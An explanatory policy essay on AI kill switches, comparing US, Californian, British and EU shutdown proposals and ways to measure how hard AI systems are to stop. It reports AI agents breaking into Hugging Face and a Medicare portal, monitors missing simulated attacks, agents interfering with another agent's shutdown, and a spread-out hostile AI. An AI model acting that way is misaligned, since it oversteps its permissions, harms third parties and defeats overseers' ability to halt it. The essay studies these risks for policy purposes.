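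Factories have had kill switches for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. But a refinery has one operator who controls the whole plant, while the copies of an AI model may belong to thousands of people. The effect of a kill-switch law therefore depends on whom it lets a government command and which copies those people control.

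### Where an order can take effect

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several "intervention levels", from the chips that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or company with the technical means to stop the model at that level, who need not be the model's developer. The table gives typical owners and examples.

| Level | Who usually controls it | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
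|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The owner of the machine | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of one type |
| Data centre | The company that operates it | Cut the power to one rack of servers | Shut the whole building |
| Network | Internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Model service | The developer or a company that hosts the model | Block one kind of request | Stop the model for everybody |
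| Account | The company that provides the service | Suspend one user | Close a customer's whole account |
| Credentials | Whoever runs the systems an agent logs in to | Cancel one password | Cancel every password the agent could use |

Companies already sell tools for some of these levels. The Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the agent's credentials. An agent that can no longer log in to a bank cannot move money there, even if the model behind it is still running.

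The most ambitious chip-level controls are still proposals. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security suggested that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea, in which each chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came. Such a chip would halt any model it was running, including one its owner had downloaded. But chips already sold without the mechanism would be unaffected, and Axios reports that existing versions of the technology need to be made harder to circumvent.

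### Why broader stops do more damage

Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the broader a stop is, the more collateral damage it may cause. Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted model that has 10 million other users, and one of the data centres that run it also holds a hospital's records. Suspending the fraudster's account would affect only him, while stopping the model would affect the other 10 million users too. Shutting down the data centre would also cut the hospital off from its records, and the fraudster might not notice, because the company could answer his requests from another building.

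A stop can also be too narrow. If an engineer disconnected the chips that were answering the fraudster, the company's software would send his next request to another running copy. The account is the right level at which to stop him, because only the account separates him from everybody else.

If a fraudster has downloaded the model and runs it himself, there is no account to suspend. The police could seize his server without harming anyone else, but they would have to find it. If they know only that it is one of 5,000 rented servers in a particular building, they could search for it while the fraud continues, or cut the power and also disconnect the customers using the other 4,999. Spending more on finding copies can therefore reduce the harm to others from halting them.

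Before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who can carry that out, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues expect this to be harder when an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, because several owners may then have to act together.

Somebody also has to notice the problem. Axios reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But when Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight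 every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks for the test, so they may have been harder to spot than an ordinary fault.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which was introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Hall, the bill was still in committee in mid-September.

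The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate. The company would then have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check.

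The company would also have to preserve the model's weights. This would help investigators find out what went wrong and let the company restart the system once it was safe.

#### What would count as an incident

Four kinds of event outside testing would allow an order:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
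- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Most of this list concerns systems that resist, hide or pursue goals of their own. If a criminal used a compliant model to attack a power grid, the government would probably have to rely on the rule about deaths and economic damage, so it could act only after the harm was done. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether the attack was "unintended", because the criminal intended it but the developer did not.

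#### Which copies the bill would reach

The bill applies to a company only if it operates an AI system or a product that includes one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

The bill most obviously targets OpenAI and Anthropic. It might also cover a large cloud company that sold access to another developer's open-weight model, but it would not cover a small one. It would exempt a bank that ran a downloaded model only for its own staff, or a criminal who ran one on a private server, because neither offers the model to anyone else. It would also exempt a developer that published weights without running a service.

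The $100 million cost threshold could exclude some capable open models. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the total would have to be many times higher to reach the threshold.

The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available. A later rule could therefore cover more of the companies that host open models.

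The bill does not exempt servers abroad, so an American company would have to be able to halt its copies in Ireland as well as in Virginia. The department could also investigate in other countries where the law allowed it. But a foreign company with no American assets or customers would have little reason to obey.

These limits fit the problem the sponsors have in mind. In an interview reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said Congress needed to act that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. The bill would be a reasonable response to those incidents, but it does not provide a way to stop a model whose weights are public.

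Even a company that an order could reach might hesitate to obey it. The largest fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, while a company that earned $50 billion a year from one model would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times as much. The fine alone might not persuade such a company to comply, but the government could also go to court, and few large companies would openly defy an order after a disaster.

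#### Other bills in Congress

Two American bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them on 16 September, and the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro. Feldgoise and colleagues count Kean's bill among recent proposals to require kill switches. If either bill places this duty on developers, it will run into the same difficulty with published weights. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would instead have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

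### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). A full shutdown meant halting the model's training and every copy or altered version that the developer controlled. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made explicit that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control after open-model developers objected that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

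On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revisited the idea of a kill switch. It told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether one was feasible. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) points out that the order did not impose one. One idea under consideration was to require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

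The agencies' report recommends going further, by requiring companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a system themselves.

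California could act earlier than the federal government could under Lieu's bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, but would not have to wait for deaths or damage. It would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey in the meantime.

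The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says that the proposal would also require companies to prepare their procedures with cloud providers. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. But models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the report.

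None of this is law yet. State legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Al Bayan reports that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with them on the recommendations.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, a member of parliament proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the power would let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system or of a data centre running one. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to harm human life or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure.

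The proposal names data centres, so it could reach a copy whose developer was abroad or unknown, as long as the copy ran in Britain. The requirement that the technology be "compromised" might exclude a model that was working as designed while a criminal used it.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US", a warning that British action would not protect Britain from American systems. This is a fair objection to relying on a national kill switch, because ministers in London could not shut down a data centre in Texas, but a weaker objection to having one, since Britain could still halt copies of those systems on its own territory.

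The EU already has some powers of this kind. Its AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure aimed at preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers have already received, and aims to have them returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it.

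To withdraw a downloadable model, the developer would delete its download page and hosting sites would delete their copies. Recall makes less sense, because the developer can't get back every copy or disable the ones that remain.

The definition of recall also requires only that a measure *aim* to achieve the result, so a developer might comply by warning every user it could find, even if thousands of copies survived. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy would fall outside a recall. According to Mondaq, it is also unclear how the EU would use its power over a high-risk system that ran outside the EU but did harm inside it.

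| Law or proposal | Copies run by other companies | Private copies of published weights | Servers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if the company is large and sells access | No | Yes, if the US can compel the company |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Only if the developer controls them | No | Yes, if the developer controls them |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Partly, with help from cloud providers | Hard to disable, as the state's report concedes | Mainly if the developer or cloud provider cooperates |
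| Proposed UK power | Yes, in Britain | Only if the authorities can find them in Britain | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for professional users in the EU | Mostly not | Unclear |

### Who should have the power?

A government could abuse the power to halt dangerous AI systems. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that officials and AI companies can disagree over what a model should be allowed to do. A president might threaten a shutdown to win such a dispute or to stop a model from producing output critical of him, and the threat could work even if he never carried it out.

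Lieu's bill contains some protection against unjustified orders. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress, and the company could appeal to a federal court. But the company would have to obey first, and if the Secretary did not answer a request to reconsider within five days, the request would count as denied. An unjustified order could therefore do weeks of damage before a judge overturned it.

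Supporters reply that governments can already shut down AI services, with fewer rules. Lieu complains that the present arrangement offers nothing between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world", and argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. His bill would let officials slow or restrict a system before shutting it off. Mondaq reports that American technology companies also want a transparent law, because export controls are open to political pressure. This is a strong argument for clear rules, but the bill would leave export controls in place, so a president could still use them to avoid its procedure.

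Critics also doubt that the rules are clear enough. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, a *Lawfare* article written with Lisa Klaassen, Frazier (2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill says who gives the order and what the company must be able to stop, but its triggers are much vaguer. A loss of control includes any case where a system pursues an unintended goal by disobeying its operator in a "high-stakes context". A hospital's AI system that kept writing long summaries after doctors had asked for short ones might qualify. The government would be unlikely to shut it down, since its response must be proportionate, but the wording leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

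### Could the switch itself be dangerous?

A mechanism that can quickly halt an important system is an attractive target for hackers. If they stole the means to issue a shutdown command, they could disable thousands of businesses without attacking any of them directly. The danger grows with the number of systems the switch can stop. A stolen password for one company's account could stop that company's agents, while control of a signal that every chip needs could stop a country's data centres.

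Such a signal could also fail by accident. If the computers that send it worked 99.99 percent of the time, they would still be down for about 53 minutes a year (0.0001 × 525,600 minutes). Chips that stopped after one missed message would stop during any such outage. Letting them run for an hour without a signal would prevent most accidental shutdowns but also give a dangerous system another hour to run. Engineers could reduce the risk by using several independent senders, though each would need protection from attackers.

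Even an authorised shutdown could disrupt essential services. Barlet, of Illumio, tells ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Customers would probably bear most of the cost. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend its service when the law prohibits it and exclude liability for the resulting losses. Lieu's bill offers customers no compensation.

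The bill requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the shutdown rules. They must also consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The replacement would help only if it did not have the same fault. Supporters add that safeguards can encourage people to use AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Barlet similarly argues that companies invest more readily when they know the rules. But if they are right, a kill switch could increase dependence on AI and so make officials more reluctant to use the switch.

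Vermeer, the RAND scientist, thinks companies' reluctance may be the main problem even when stopping a system is technically easy. He tells Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because shutting down a system is costly and helps their competitors. A government order could overcome that reluctance, though the company's customers would put pressure on officials.

### Last resorts against a system that has spread

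In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered what governments could do if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world. The options included disabling electronics over large areas, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI agents to hunt the system down. He found that all had serious drawbacks and none could be relied on to work.

Disabling electronics would destroy much of what governments were trying to protect, because hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries depend on working computers. Many people could die if these services failed. Shutting down the internet would require many countries and companies to cooperate, and would cut off the communications they needed to organise the response. Software agents released to hunt an AI system could damage other computers, and their makers might struggle to stop them.

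This damage could be worth accepting to prevent extinction, but a measure that may fail is justified only if the danger is more likely. Suppose an internet shutdown that was certain to work would be worthwhile whenever the probability of harm was above 10 percent. If the shutdown had only a one in four chance of working, the probability of harm would have to be above 40 percent. Officials would have to be much surer of the danger at a time when they might know very little about it.

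Vermeer was considering a hostile system, but shutting down the internet would work even less well against private copies of a compliant one, because a downloaded model can run without a connection. Criminals could keep using a copy to plan an attack while hospitals and banks had no internet access.

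## How shutdown difficulty could be measured

A government that is already considering an internet shutdown has noticed the problem too late. To act sooner, it would need signs that stopping AI systems is getting harder. Such signs are hard to choose because finding the copies, halting them and coping without them can each get harder independently.

### What a useful indicator needs

An indicator is a number that people track because they cannot easily observe the thing they care about. A useful indicator of shutdown difficulty would meet three requirements:

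1. It tracks one part of stopping. A number that mixes all three parts can stay level while one of them gets much worse.
2. People can measure it repeatedly in the same way. A single survey shows how things stand, but not where they are heading.
3. It moves before people lose the ability to stop the system. A count of the copies that survived a failed recall would come too late to help.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because people need time to respond to a warning. An indicator gives enough warning only if

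W > A + R,

where W is the time between the warning and the loss of the ability to stop, A is the time people take to agree on a response and R is the time they take to carry it out. Suppose a group of hospitals would take six months to agree on a training programme and 18 months to train enough staff to work without AI. A warning that came a year before they lost the ability to do so would be a year too late.

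### Seven candidates

| Indicator | What it measures | Recent value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between open and closed models | How soon an ability gets beyond recall | 6 to 12 months, in estimates from 2024 and 2025 | It varies between tasks, and a longer lag does not remove abilities that are already public |
| Price of hardware that runs the best open model | How many people could run a private copy | Roughly $270,000 for a model with about a trillion weights | It rises when developers publish bigger models, even if smaller ones are just as dangerous |
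| Number of independent hosts | How many owners someone would have to find | 175,108 servers over 293 days, of which about 23,000 stayed online | It leaves out private machines and includes many that run only small models |
| Share of chips in known data centres | How much hardware officials could easily reach | 27 percent in a group of more than 60 large sites, some unfinished | The share can rise while the number of chips elsewhere also rises |
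| Largest model served by a decentralized network | Whether small machines can replace large servers | 176 billion weights in a 2023 test, at less than one token a second | A network may run a large model too slowly to be useful, or rely on a company that could stop it |
| Losses per day of outage | The cost of doing without a system | Not measured as a total | Short outages let people postpone their work |
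| Time needed to return to a tested fallback | How long the worst losses would last | Not measured | A test with extra staff and plenty of notice looks better than a real emergency |

Because open models lag behind closed ones, governments get some warning of what open models will be able to do. If a hosted model showed a dangerous ability in January and the lag was 6 to 12 months, a government could expect an open model to have the same ability between July and the following January. This may be enough time to test new models before release, but not to complete the hospitals' two-year programme.

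Hardware prices would be a more useful measure if they were tracked for a specific ability instead of for the best open model. Researchers could choose a dangerous task and record the price of the cheapest machine on which any open model can do it. This price would fall sharply once a model small enough for a gaming computer could do the task, even if the hardware needed to run the best open model had become more expensive.

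The share of chips in known data centres needs a similar correction. Suppose officials know the location of 90 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, which leaves 2 million unaccounted for. A year later, they know the location of 95 percent, but the stock has grown by a factor of 2.6 to 52 million. The unaccounted-for hardware has grown by 30 percent, to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, even though the share in known data centres has risen.

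### Why downloads and adoption are poor substitutes

Download counts don't measure how many copies of a model are running, although people often use them to judge how far it has spread because websites publish them. A company whose software downloads a model again for each of 1,000 daily tests adds 30,000 downloads a month and may keep no copy. A cloud company can download the same model once and run 5,000 copies.

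To get from downloads to running copies, a researcher would need to know how many different people or organisations kept the file, what share of them are running it and how many copies each one runs. Suppose 3 million downloads left 300,000 holders, 2 percent of whom are running an average of 1.5 copies each. That makes

300,000 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 9,000

running copies. If there were a million holders instead, and 10 percent ran three copies each, the total would be 300,000. The same download count is compatible with both. Records from the companies that run the models are a much better guide to hosted copies, though they leave out private ones.

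Adoption and dependence can even move in opposite directions. For example, ten hospitals might use an AI system, and each would lose $200,000 a day without it. Two years later, twenty hospitals might use it, but because all of them have practised working without it, each would lose only $50,000 a day. Adoption would have doubled, while the total daily loss would have fallen from $2 million to $1 million.

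### Drills as a direct measure

A shutdown drill comes closer than these indicators to measuring the difficulty directly. Someone orders a team to halt a system, and observers record how long the halt takes, what share of the running copies the team finds and which services fail.

The time from a shutdown order to a halt depends on what counts as a halt. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so a screen could show no activity while money is still moving. In guidance from August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models. The measurement should therefore continue until the agent's earlier instructions have also stopped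 taking effect.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost its access to other systems and is no longer doing anything. It recommends testing agents in teams and giving them no access until they pass. A study described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* gives some support for testing in teams. Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models for interference with another agent's shutdown, and found it in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The experiments were artificial, but a company that drilled its agents one at a time would miss this behaviour.

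The share of copies found is harder to measure because nobody knows how many exist. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said.

Inspectors could get round this problem by planting copies of their own. Suppose they secretly start 50 extra copies of a model on a company's machines and then order the company to halt every copy. If its engineers find 45 of the 50, they have probably found about 90 percent of the real copies. If they also halted 3,600 real copies, there were probably around 4,000 in total (3,600 / 0.9), so about 400 are still running. With only 50 planted copies, the true share of real copies found could easily be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. The method also works only if the planted copies are as hard to find as the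 real ones. A government could try it on open-weight models by asking volunteers to run copies at home and counting how many its investigators find within a month.

Drills can also underestimate the loss from stopping. A single hospital that switches off its AI for a day can borrow nurses from nearby hospitals and postpone routine operations. It may not be able to do so under a real order that covers those hospitals too and lasts for weeks. Larger drills would measure the loss better but could harm patients, so a sensible programme would start with one ward at a quiet time and expand only after the staff had coped.

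### What AI companies and governments have rehearsed

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that some AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a serious AI incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include damage to banks, telecommunications, power and water, and one concern is how to educate Congress afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said that in the company's exercises, "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios".

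In this kind of discussion, known as a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis and the participants explain what they would do. This can expose confusion about who is in charge, but it doesn't show how long a halt would take. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports that the software company CYGNVS advises choosing measures of success in advance, such as response time. Brian Donohue of Daylight Security told him that without a clear aim, the exercise turns into a role-playing game.

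The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an unplanned test of how quickly a model can be withdrawn. The government's letter arrived in the late afternoon, Eastern time, and Anthropic cut off its customers the same day, so the halt took less than ten hours even if the day is counted in California time, where the company has its headquarters. That is a useful measurement for a hosted model, but it covers only public access, and Anthropic did not have to find copies on other people's computers.

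OpenAI's 30-minute target for dealing with severe alerts covers one step of the process. Surprise drills could show whether staff meet it. The company said in a letter to Congress, reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'*, that it eventually wants its monitoring systems to shut down seriously dangerous activity automatically.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says most AI companies have ways of switching off their systems. But according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), he regards how to verify this as a question for the wider policy debate. Newsom's executive order in California asked for recommendations on shutdown mechanisms and for continuing independent checks that they work. The AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. Congress is weaker on this point because officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one in a real incident. It does not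 require regular drills, although officials could recommend them in the voluntary standards they must publish under the bill.

A drill should include the legal steps as well as the technical ones. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80 percent had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. For example, an engineer might have known what to switch off, but nobody had clear authority to order it. The incidents are not a representative sample of all AI use, because a problem that someone stops immediately may never be recorded as an incident. Still, a company that timed only its engineers could miss the most common obstacle in Perez's collection.

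### What banks have to test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must test these plans and review them periodically. A bank that used a hosted AI model to approve payments would probably need such a plan.

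Britain's critical third parties regime, which also began in January 2025, puts duties on the suppliers themselves. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the supplier must then test whether it could keep its most important services running during a severe disruption. British regulators separately expect banks to plan how they would leave their important suppliers, including at short notice.

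An exit test resembles an order to stop an AI system more closely than a recovery test does. Even if a supplier can recover well from a power cut, this won't help its customers if the government has forbidden it to provide the service. An exit test shows whether a bank can manage without the supplier, but if the bank simply switches to another AI model, the test doesn't show whether it can manage without AI.

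Such tests can go beyond paperwork. In 2024, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a hypothetical cyberattack that damaged the databases behind their main systems, and it required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery. It concluded that the banks had plans but needed to improve them.

A plan for replacing a system does not guarantee that the replacement will work, as the British bank TSB found in April 2018 when it moved its customers' records from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data arrived safely, but the new system failed, and up to 1.9 million customers were locked out of their accounts. TSB had planned to complete the move in a weekend, but service did not return to normal until December. The bank had tested the performance of only one of the new system's two data centres. TSB had also chosen the date and had years to prepare,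 unlike a company that suddenly loses an AI system.

### How long it takes to notice

A drill usually begins with an order, but a real emergency begins earlier, when the system starts doing harm. The total time is

T = detection + attribution + decision + halting,

where detection means noticing that something is wrong and attribution means working out which system is responsible.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its technical report, or 19 July, according to Digital Trends. The company therefore took eight or nine days from the start of the attack, or six or seven from the end, to identify its agents as the probable source.

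A faster off switch would have made little difference, because detection and attribution took six days. Cutting the limit for responding to an alert from 30 minutes to 15 would have shortened the whole process by less than 0.2 percent. Cutting detection and attribution to one day would have saved five days.

The delay was much longer in another case, in which OpenAI learned only months later that its models had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. According to The Western Journal's *Top Executives Preparing Together for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated that Australian officials would probably never have found out if the company had not told them. If so, officials could not have ordered the models stopped until OpenAI reported the access.

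Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and known detection delays are a biased sample because they exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered. Better monitoring could raise the average delay at first, as investigators uncover old incidents. Testers can avoid this bias by staging harmless incidents without warning and timing how long a company takes to notice them.

The rules for reporting incidents could also produce a misleading figure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If a company took four months to notice an intrusion and one day to report it, its reporting time would be one day. Regulators who want to measure how quickly companies detect incidents would also need to collect the date each incident began and the evidence for that date. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI declined to give members of Congress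 the logs they requested from the July incident, which left them reliant on the company's own account.

### Why one combined score would hide what matters

Two invented systems show the problem with adding these measurements together. The first is a hosted medical scheduler that assigns beds, staff and operating theatres in 150 hospitals. One company runs all 400 copies and could halt them in five minutes, but the hospitals have never practised working without it. The second is a small open-weight coding model that fits on an ordinary laptop. About half of its running copies are on a few large platforms and the rest on private computers, but its users could switch to a similar model the same day.

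Each part of stopping gets a score from 0 (easy) to 10 (extremely hard).

| Part of stopping | Medical scheduler | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the copies | 0 | 5 |
| Halting them | 1 | 4 |
| Bearing the loss | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The totals are equal, but the two systems need different remedies. Hospitals could make the scheduler easier to stop by keeping paper schedules and training staff to use them. Those measures would not help stop the coding model, for which the government would need agreements with platforms and a way to find private copies.

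The ranking also depends on the choice of weights, which is arbitrary because no measurement can show which weights are right. If an official counts the loss twice, the scheduler scores 19 and the coding model 11. If she counts finding the copies twice instead, the scheduler scores 10 and the coding model 15.

An average can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose the hospitals hold regular drills and the scheduler's score for loss falls from 9 to 3, reducing its total to 4. Meanwhile, the coding model spreads to more private computers, and its scores for finding and halting rise to 8 and 7, raising its total to 16. The average for the two systems is still 10, but the coding model's spread may be permanent, and the scheduler's improvement will last only as long as the hospitals keep practising.

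Neither score measures how dangerous the system is. If the coding model is harmless, it hardly matters how difficult it would be to stop. A government should therefore first test what systems can do, and then look separately at the three parts of stopping for those that could cause serious harm.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Even good indicators might not show when a country was about to lose its ability to stop dangerous AI. Barnett thinks there are no reliable signs before a "point of no return", after which restraint would be impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can predict what abilities a model will have before it is trained. Nor can anyone yet measure whether a model could drive the development of dangerous successors by itself. Barnett adds that existing tests often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate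 into a level of risk.

Barnett therefore recommends acting early, while options remain open. In the terms used for the hospitals, if W is unknown and could be close to zero, it isn't safe to wait for a warning before preparing. His proposals include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities, incidents and hardware stocks. He also suggests protecting whistleblowers and perhaps placing permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. These measures would prepare governments to restrain AI development later without halting it now, and Barnett considers the burden today relatively small.

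Thorstad has the opposite worry, that people will take expensive precautions against a danger they have misdiagnosed. He writes about resistance to shutdown, and wants better evidence of it before people accept such precautions. He calls the performance that a system gives up for safety a "safety tax". He thinks some of these taxes are justified, for instance to protect privacy, but warns that a mistaken diagnosis can waste money and attention that people need elsewhere.

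The same standard applies to obstacles that do not depend on resistance. If a government banned open-weight models because download counts had doubled, it would harm researchers and small companies because of a number that does not measure how many copies are running. The ban would also not help a hospital that could not manage without a hosted scheduler.

Barnett's claim is strongest for chips and for the abilities of future models, where the dangerous threshold is unknown. It is weaker for dependence, because a hospital can measure its ability to work without AI by trying it. For released weights, the irreversible step is at least easy to identify in advance, because a developer loses control of the weights when it chooses to publish them. Testers can examine the model before then, although they may still miss a dangerous ability.

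The two positions also conflict less over light measures than over burdensome ones. Drills, chip records and incident reports would produce much of the evidence that Thorstad's standard requires, and a government could abandon them if they turned out to be unnecessary, so it makes sense to start them now. A permanent ban on private AI servers would be harder to justify on present evidence, because it would place a heavy burden on people who had done nothing wrong. The case for acting on weaker evidence is strongest just before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model that may help people make biological weapons. A three-month delay for further tests would have some drawbacks, but the developer could still publish the model afterwards.

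Some of Barnett's early measures may be more burdensome than he suggests. For example, steering small buyers towards rented chips would burden them much more than asking them to fill in a form about the chips they own. Governments would do better to judge each proposal separately than to accept or reject early action as a whole.

### Readings that should lower concern

People who worry about shutdown difficulty should be able to say what evidence would make them worry less, ideally before they see the results. For hosted systems, the most reassuring evidence would be a series of surprise drills in which companies halted every copy planted for the test within minutes and customers carried on safely without AI. Even if a shutdown procedure worked in 20 out of 20 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1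 percent would take about 300 successes in a row. Companies could run that many drills fairly quickly on individual agents, but not on a whole national service.

There would be less reason for concern about dependence if the losses from each day of outage fell while use of AI grew, or if hospitals and banks repeatedly switched to methods without AI before the loss of a service became unsafe. Results from a whole organisation on an ordinary working day would be stronger evidence than results from one department with extra staff.

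A growing lag between open-weight and closed models would be mildly reassuring. It would be much more reassuring if the best open-weight models kept failing tests of dangerous abilities even after skilled testers had retrained them and given them suitable documents. A fall in the share of chips that are unaccounted for would be reassuring only if their number fell too. Slow decentralized networks would be reassuring only for models too large to run on one affordable machine.

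A year without a known disaster should lower concern only slightly, unless independent tests show that companies notice most incidents quickly. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Australian officials might have counted June 2026 as a month without incidents.
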